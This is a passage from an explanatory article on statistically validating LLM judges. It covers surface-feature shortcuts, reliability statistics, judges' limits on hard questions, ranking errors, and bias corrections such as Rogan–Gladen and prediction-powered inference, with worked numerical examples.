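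### Labels that surface features can predict

If judges miss changes in quality, ordinary validation should reveal it, unless the labels can be matched without assessing the quality. Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple statistical models on well-known sets of labels. These models used surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. They had to predict which of two answers each set marked as better, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

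| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the makers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the makers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the makers built each pair | 54.7% |

The paper gives this range as 55% to 67% across five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no comparable figure.

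On MT-Bench, the 2026 judges agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes that named a winner. The surface model's agreement was therefore at least halfway from the level of guessing to that of a modern judge. This does not show that the judges used the same shortcuts, because the surface model learned from each set's own labels, whereas a judge usually works from a prompt alone. Surface models also did poorly on sets they weren't trained on, with kappas of 0.16 and 0.11 in the only two cases the researchers could test.

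Surface features can also correlate with real quality. When one answer is complete and the other breaks off halfway, the complete one is usually both longer and better. MT-Bench included some very weak models, so such cases probably explain part of the 67.4%. People may also simply prefer longer answers, as voters on Chatbot Arena tend to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

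A researcher can learn more by checking the pairs on which the surface model is wrong. Here are two imaginary judges with the same overall agreement on 1,000 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the surface model is right (670 pairs) | 600 | 670 |
| Agreement where the surface model is wrong (330 pairs) | 250 | 180 |
| Overall agreement | 85% | 85% |

Judge B is right on 55% of the second group, little better than chance, so it probably relies on surface features. Judge A is right on 76%, so it must also be using something else. Some drop is normal even for a good judge, because pairs that don't fit the surface pattern may also be harder. It therefore helps to know how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

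Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can create another. RewardBench tried to stop longer answers from winning by default, but the better answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of its pairs, so always picking the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time. RM-Bench did better by writing each answer in three styles and comparing answers across styles, which left the surface model only slightly above chance.

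### Reliability statistics without human labels

A team that distrusts its human labels might turn to a statistic that needs none, such as KR-20, the measure of a checklist's internal consistency. For *K* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, it is approximately:

KR-20 ≈ *K r̄* / (1 + (*K* − 1) *r̄*)

The KR-20 formula does not take into account whether the verdicts are correct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* showed this with 180 short science answers built from known components, so the right verdict on every checklist item was certain. Each checklist had ten items with an average correlation of 0.098, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, yet its KR-20 was within 0.001 of the value for a judge with no errors.

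The close match was partly luck. Claude's errors tended to occur together, which raised KR-20. If the same number of errors had been scattered, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. The choice of answers matters far more. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. A team could therefore make its judge look reliable just by adding some very good and very bad answers.

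Measured against the correct verdicts, Claude accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so it would be sensible to rewrite those five first.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the judge from the answers. Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, assumes that each answer has an underlying quality, θ. The probability that a judge gives it a score of at least *k* is:

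P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_*k*)))

Here β_*k* is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least *k*, and α is how sharply its scores respond to quality. If α is 2 and β_4 is 0.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4, and an answer of quality 0 has a 27% chance.

Choi and colleagues added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt and estimated α and β separately for each version. This does measure something about the judge, because the answers stay the same while the instructions vary. They also calculated a reliability ratio:

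reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

None of the seven judges met the standards for both prompt consistency and reliability on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on 6 of 20.

Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that this reliability ratio, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the average uncertainty is 0.2, reliability is 0.80 when the variance in quality is 0.8 but only 0.60 when it is 0.3, so the same judge would pass on the first set of answers and fail on the second.

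The model infers θ from the judge's own scores, so if a judge consistently rewarded length, θ would measure length, and the reliability could still be excellent. The study's image judges had reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest range of any benchmark, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same images. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. The lack of correlation for images is a serious problem because one of the criteria was how good a picture looks, and human judgement is close to being what that criterion is meant to measure.

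### Questions the judge cannot answer

Checking a hard answer often requires the knowledge needed to write one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, producing 1,200 responses, and three people marked each response as correct or incorrect. The financial professionals marked the answers to their own questions.

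The researchers then asked models to pick the correct answer from pairs that contained one right and one wrong answer. They compared questions that the judge had answered correctly itself with questions it had got wrong. The figures are kappas with the experts:

| Judge | Reference answer in the prompt | Questions the judge got right | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
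| | Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| | Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | None | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| | Its own | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| | Written by a person | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could solve but poorly on the rest. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse on questions it had got wrong, because the prompt then presented a mistake as the solution. Giving it a correct reference restored most of the agreement.

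The gain from giving the judge a reference answer slightly overstates how much better it judges, because the human markers saw the same reference. A mistake in it could have misled both in the same way. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

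Having people verify a model's answers is a reasonable shortcut to good references. On questions GPT-4o could solve, the average kappa across five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once people had confirmed that they were correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong, so using a model's answers unchecked can be worse than giving the judge no reference.

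The models in this study are old, and current ones can solve many more of the questions. The problem remains for questions that are still too hard for the judge, and developers often need those questions to evaluate a new model.

Human raters without the right expertise have the same weakness. Someone who doesn't know the rules for lease accounting can overlook the same mistake as the judge, so the two will agree. Expertise doesn't remove all doubt either. The three markers were unanimous on only 54% of the responses, and the researchers excluded another 14% as too ambiguous to use.

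A judge may also overrate its own answers. In *No Free Labels*, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or used one they had written.

All the answers in MT-Bench come from models, so it cannot be used to test whether a judge also prefers its own writing to a person's. A company that wants to use a judge to decide whether a chatbot writes better than the company's staff needs to include the staff's writing in the validation set. It should also try a judge from a different developer, which may favor the chatbot's answers less, and compare both judges' verdicts with those of experts who don't know who wrote each answer.

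### Evidence beyond agreement

Items with known answers are the most direct check on correctness. Results are most useful when researchers separate the questions the judge can solve from those it cannot, since an average hides the difference that Krumdick and colleagues found. Known answers help less with open-ended qualities. Planting a false date in an essay can show whether a judge catches the error, but not whether it recognises a dull argument.

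Controlled edits cover more of those qualities, and they need only a modest number of texts. For a judge of medical advice, a set might look like this:

| Edit | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| Change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg | Get worse |
| Delete the advice to see a doctor about chest pain | Get worse |
| Turn a list into a paragraph | Stay the same |
| Add a polite opening sentence | Stay the same |

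If the judge responds correctly to 45 of 50 harmful edits, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 79% to 96%. That is narrow enough to identify a judge that misses most changes, as those in Chen and colleagues' study did. People should check the edits before running the test, because about half of the supposedly harmless ones in that study were unusable. Artificial mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so a high score is less conclusive than a low one.

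Later outcomes can show whether a judge's scores matter in practice. A company could check whether customers who received highly rated replies were less likely to contact it again about the same problem, and a software team could check whether highly rated code had fewer bugs after a month. Hard requests tend to produce both lower scores and worse outcomes, which can distort these comparisons. Comparing different answers to the same kind of request reduces the distortion. Outcomes also take time to observe, and some are ambiguous, since a customer who doesn't contact the company again may have given up.

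Real work can also reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as people. The leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard expected of employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A developer could check an AI judge by seeing whether the model it ranks higher also does better at real work.

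## From agreement to correct scores and rankings

Even a judge that assesses the right quality and agrees with people on most items can put two models in the wrong order if its mistakes favour one of them.

### Errors that differ between models

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B answers 55% correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from both, but it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because B sounds more confident.

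| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 0.90 × 60% = 54% | 0.90 × 55% = 49.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.10 × 40% = 4% | 0.30 × 45% = 13.5% |
| Score the judge reports | 58% | 63% |
| True score | 60% | 55% |
| Agreement with the truth | 90% | 81% |

The judge agrees with the truth on about 85% of items, but it puts B 5 points ahead when A is really 5 points ahead.

Judge errors do much less harm when their rates are the same for both models. If the judge accepted 20% of the wrong answers from each model, it would report 62% for A and 58.5% for B, which keeps the right order but shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3.5. With equal error rates, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The judge's sensitivity to right answers is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, so J is 0.7.

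*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of a model's answers, the model's score can be wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). With 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 points, and guaranteeing the order of models 2 points apart would require agreement above 99%. This is the worst case, because real judges' errors usually cancel partly.

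A judge that is weaker than the models it judges can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge marks 100 yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge gives X a score of 95 because X shares 15 of its mistakes, and gives Y only 85 because Y shares 5. Dorner and colleagues showed this with artificially built models like X and Y. When they had Llama 3 70B judge ten real models on the knowledge test MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

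Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the study of nine Chatbot Arena models, Han and Kim also took a majority vote of their five judges. The vote ordered four of the 36 model pairs differently from the human voters, while the two best single judges each differed on two. Nine models are too few to show that voting makes rankings worse, but the result gives no reason to expect voting to correct them.

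### How well judges rank models

To measure these effects on a larger scale, Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Ten language models, each used with four kinds of prompt, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of the 63 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts.

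The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it ordered about one pair in twelve differently from the voters. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The type of prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Asking for a score from 0 to 100, or for a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed opponent, though GPT-4o was an exception.

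Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias towards each model, which is the average difference between the win rates that the judge and the voters gave it. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated an early version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 across the judges' rankings. Some judges favoured their own answers, but not consistently across prompts.

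Judges with more uneven biases ranked the models less well (the correlation was −0.56). Judges that exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models tended to rank them better. For example, when voters preferred the stronger model 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it over 90% of the time. This exaggeration distorts the win rate but doesn't change the models' order, so it is harmless to someone who only needs a ranking.

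The voters and the judges assessed answers to different prompts, and the voters have biases of their own. Some of what the study counts as bias towards Athene-70B could therefore be a difference between the voters' and the judges' preferences.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a researcher knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from its score to the true one. The Rogan–Gladen formula, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, does this:

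true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.80, or 60%. For model B, it gives (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.60, or 55%, which puts the two models back in the correct order.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an uncorrected judge tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. With B's error rates, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

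In practice, the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *p* is the reported score from *n* answers, θ is the corrected score, *se* and *sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of answers that people labelled right and wrong. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 of B's answers and people label 100 answers right and 100 wrong. If the researcher treats the judge's error rates as exactly known, the 95% interval for B is 53% to 57%. Including the uncertainty in those rates widens it to 46% to 64%. Having the judge mark a million answers would barely narrow the wider interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

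With another 200 labels for A, the corrected difference between the models is 5 points, give or take 10. The correction has removed the false result, but it hasn't shown that A is better.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to check the corrected win rates. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, extending about 9 to 13 points on either side.

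If people are labelling answers anyway, a researcher could skip the judge and count how many answers those people accept. Lee and colleagues found that this is often more precise than using the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the Rogan–Gladen correction can be more precise than human labels alone, even for a model that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

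### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores the share of answers that people accepted. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses both:

estimate = judge's average on many items + average of (human − judge) on a few items

Suppose the judge accepts 63% of B's 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of them and accept 56%, while the judge accepts 64% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 63% − 8 points, or 55%.

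The human labels alone would have given 56%. The judge helps because it accepted a slightly larger share of the 200 answers than of the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain a few too many good answers. PPI doesn't require the judge to be accurate, because any bias from a judge that is too harsh or too lenient appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out on average.

A very poor judge could still add more noise than it removes. A refined version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

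estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on many items − judge's average on the few)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For B it is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 55.4%.

PPI needs a labelled sample that represents the items the judge will score. Suppose people label only B's answers to hard questions, of which 30% are right. With the same error rates, the judge overrates these answers by 18 points, so PPI would estimate B's overall score at 45% instead of 55%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 55%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. However, it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on hard and easy questions, which is often doubtful. Labelling a random sample of the target items is safer.

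When a leaderboard uses earlier votes to choose which pair of models to show next, it breaks another assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this case.

Neither correction can remove the raters' own mistakes, or the distortion that arises when raters must pick one of several reasonable verdicts.

### Using one correction for several models

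Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model avoids the expense of labelling a new sample each time, but this shared correction cannot reverse a wrong ranking. It divides the reported gap between two models by J, which can make the gap larger. In the example of A and B, a researcher who pooled both models' answers would find a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 80%, so J is about 0.7. The corrected scores would be 54% for A and 61% for B, which increases B's false lead from 5 points to 7.

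Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true difference was certain. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
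|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real 5-point lead into an apparent 33-point deficit. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ showed the correct model ahead but overstated its lead.

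Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting any correction. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still found a clear winner between two equally good models. When J is close to zero, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the preferred answer.

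### The limit on what a judge can save

PPI is useful because it requires fewer human labels. With enough judge verdicts, it reduces the number needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The correlation is 0.79 for model A and 0.62 for model B, so PPI saves about 63% of the human labels for A and 38% for B.

Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving is at most half when the judge is no better than the model it is judging. Their proof makes these assumptions:

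- The human label and the judge's verdict are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample of the items.
- The correction is right on average and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the items.
- The judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the items, but no more often than the model is right.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 100 of the 1,000 answers. The researcher wants to count the model's wrong answers, but the judge makes just as many mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct and the saving is 44%. If it instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the saving falls to 20%, although the judge still agrees with the truth on 90% of items.

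The result matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. Under these assumptions, better statistics can't overcome this limit, because Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method does better than PPI with the optimal weight. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes/no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

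The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. Checking a sudoku solution takes far less skill than solving the puzzle, so a judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the maximum saving rises from 50% to 75%. A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. This helped in the MMLU tests, but the saving was still below 50% when the model was stronger than the judge.

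### How many human labels to collect

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for planning a study. For a single pass rate θ, with a very large number of judge verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a 95% interval is about:

*n* = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²) / margin²

The table shows the result for a model that is right half the time, which needs the most labels:

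| Margin of error | No judge | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 96 | 72 | 49 | 18 |
| ± 5 points | 384 | 288 | 196 | 73 |
| ± 2 points | 2,401 | 1,801 | 1,225 | 456 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings reduces the number of human labels needed by only a quarter. For preferences, the correlation may be lower. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human votes between chatbots. If each side won half the time and there were no ties, the correlation would be 0.37 and the reduction about 13%. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to find the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 was likely to agree with people.

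The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) had at most 40 human labels per task and found that choosing λ from so few labels made the intervals too narrow, so it fixed λ at 1 for its human data.

Comparing two models takes more labels than scoring one. For models A and B, with 10,000 judge verdicts on each, an interval of ± 5 points for the difference needs roughly this many human labels per model:

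| Method | Labels per model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 750 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | 970 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 385 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more labels than using no judge, mainly because the judge is poor at rejecting B's wrong answers. These label counts give only about a 50% chance of detecting the true 5-point difference. An 80% chance takes about twice as many, or roughly 1,530 labels per model without the judge and 820 with PPI++.

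Comparing two models usually takes fewer human labels when people label both models' answers to the same questions, because hard questions lower both scores and the effect cancels in the difference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that this was generally more efficient on six machine translation datasets. With this design, the number of labels a judge can save depends on how well it predicts the difference in human scores between two answers to the same question. To choose a judge, they average the squared correlation between its score differences and the human ones over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means that using the judge saves about 40% of the labels. A judge that reliably preferred the worse translation would also get a high value, so the value doesn't measure agreement.

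### Picking the best of several answers

Developers also use judges to choose among several answers to one prompt, either to show a user the best one or to create training data. A judge can have a high overall correlation with people and still choose badly:

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 3 | 4 |
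| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 4 | 3 |

The judge picks the worse answer for both prompts. The correlation across all four answers is still 0.92, because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easier prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. He then compared the answers it chose with random choices and with the best possible ones:

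recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best choices − quality of random choices)

Choosing answers with the judge recovered only 21% of the possible improvement. GPT-5 picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked it to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%.

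Direct comparison looks like an easy improvement, though the 61% is probably too high for ordinary use. The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and the gains were less consistent when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers. The reference scores also came with the dataset rather than from new human ratings, so the study is better evidence of the gap between correlating with reference scores and choosing the best answer than of how well GPT-5's choices satisfy people.

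This finding seems to conflict with that of Gera and colleagues, who found that scoring answers one at a time usually beat comparing them, but the tasks are different. A tie is useless for choosing between two answers, but it has little effect on a model's average over 500 prompts.

### Choosing a statistic to fit the use

A validation study should therefore measure the decision that the judge will make:

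| Use of the judge | What to measure against human labels |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail single answers | Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at the actual pass mark |
| Report a model's pass rate | The corrected rate, with an interval that includes the labelled sample's uncertainty |
| Compare two models | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the corrected difference |
| Rank many models | Rank correlation, and the bias towards each model |
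| Pick the best of several answers | Recovery, ties and correlation within each prompt |
| Reduce human labelling | Squared correlation with the human labels |

A judge can make more accurate pass-or-fail decisions at one pass mark than at another. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. The model made the right decision on 96% of answers when the pass mark was 4 out of 10, but on only 90% when it was 6. It also scored answers almost half a point too high on average, so a school that used it would pass some students who should fail.

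Safety tests need particular care because failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a threshold when the judge is imperfect. Suppose the limit is 2% and a model fails 3% of the time. A judge that catches half of the failures and raises no false alarms is right on 98.5% of the model's answers, but it reports a failure rate of 1.5%, so the model wrongly passes.
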